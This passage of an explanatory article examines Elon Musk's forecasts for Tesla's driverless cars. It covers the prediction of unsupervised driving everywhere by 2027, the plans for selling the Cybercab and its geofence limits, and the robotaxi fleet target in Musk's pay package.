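| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving "everywhere on Earth" | 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk made the last of these forecasts at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, saying he was 99 percent confident. Ehsan pointed out that this was a personal prediction, not company guidance. Every country sets its own rules for driverless cars, and courts and insurers have to settle who pays after a crash. Musk may have meant only that the software would be able to drive anywhere, whether or not the law allowed it. Even so, Tesla was then running driverless cars in eight metro areas of two warm states, so it had no public record of how they perform in snow, on mountain roads or in Mumbai traffic.

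Musk was more cautious at the same meeting when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab. He said that "the taxi life is a hard life", that passengers sometimes do unspeakable things in the cars, and that Tesla had to be careful about expanding. He expected the company to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs, whereas in 2019 he had expected customers to own most of the robotaxis.

A private buyer would pay about $30,000 for the car and $300 a month for the software. The Cybercab has no controls and works only inside a geofence, so an owner could not drive it home from anywhere outside that area. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argued that the first buyers would be unable to use it at all. On the October call, Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said the company was trying to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year,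 but that every one built so far was going into Tesla's own fleet, according to Hogan in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*.

Musk's pay also depends partly on the size of that fleet. The package that shareholders approved in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, the same number he had predicted for 2020. On 4 December 2026 Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas, about 0.2% of that target.
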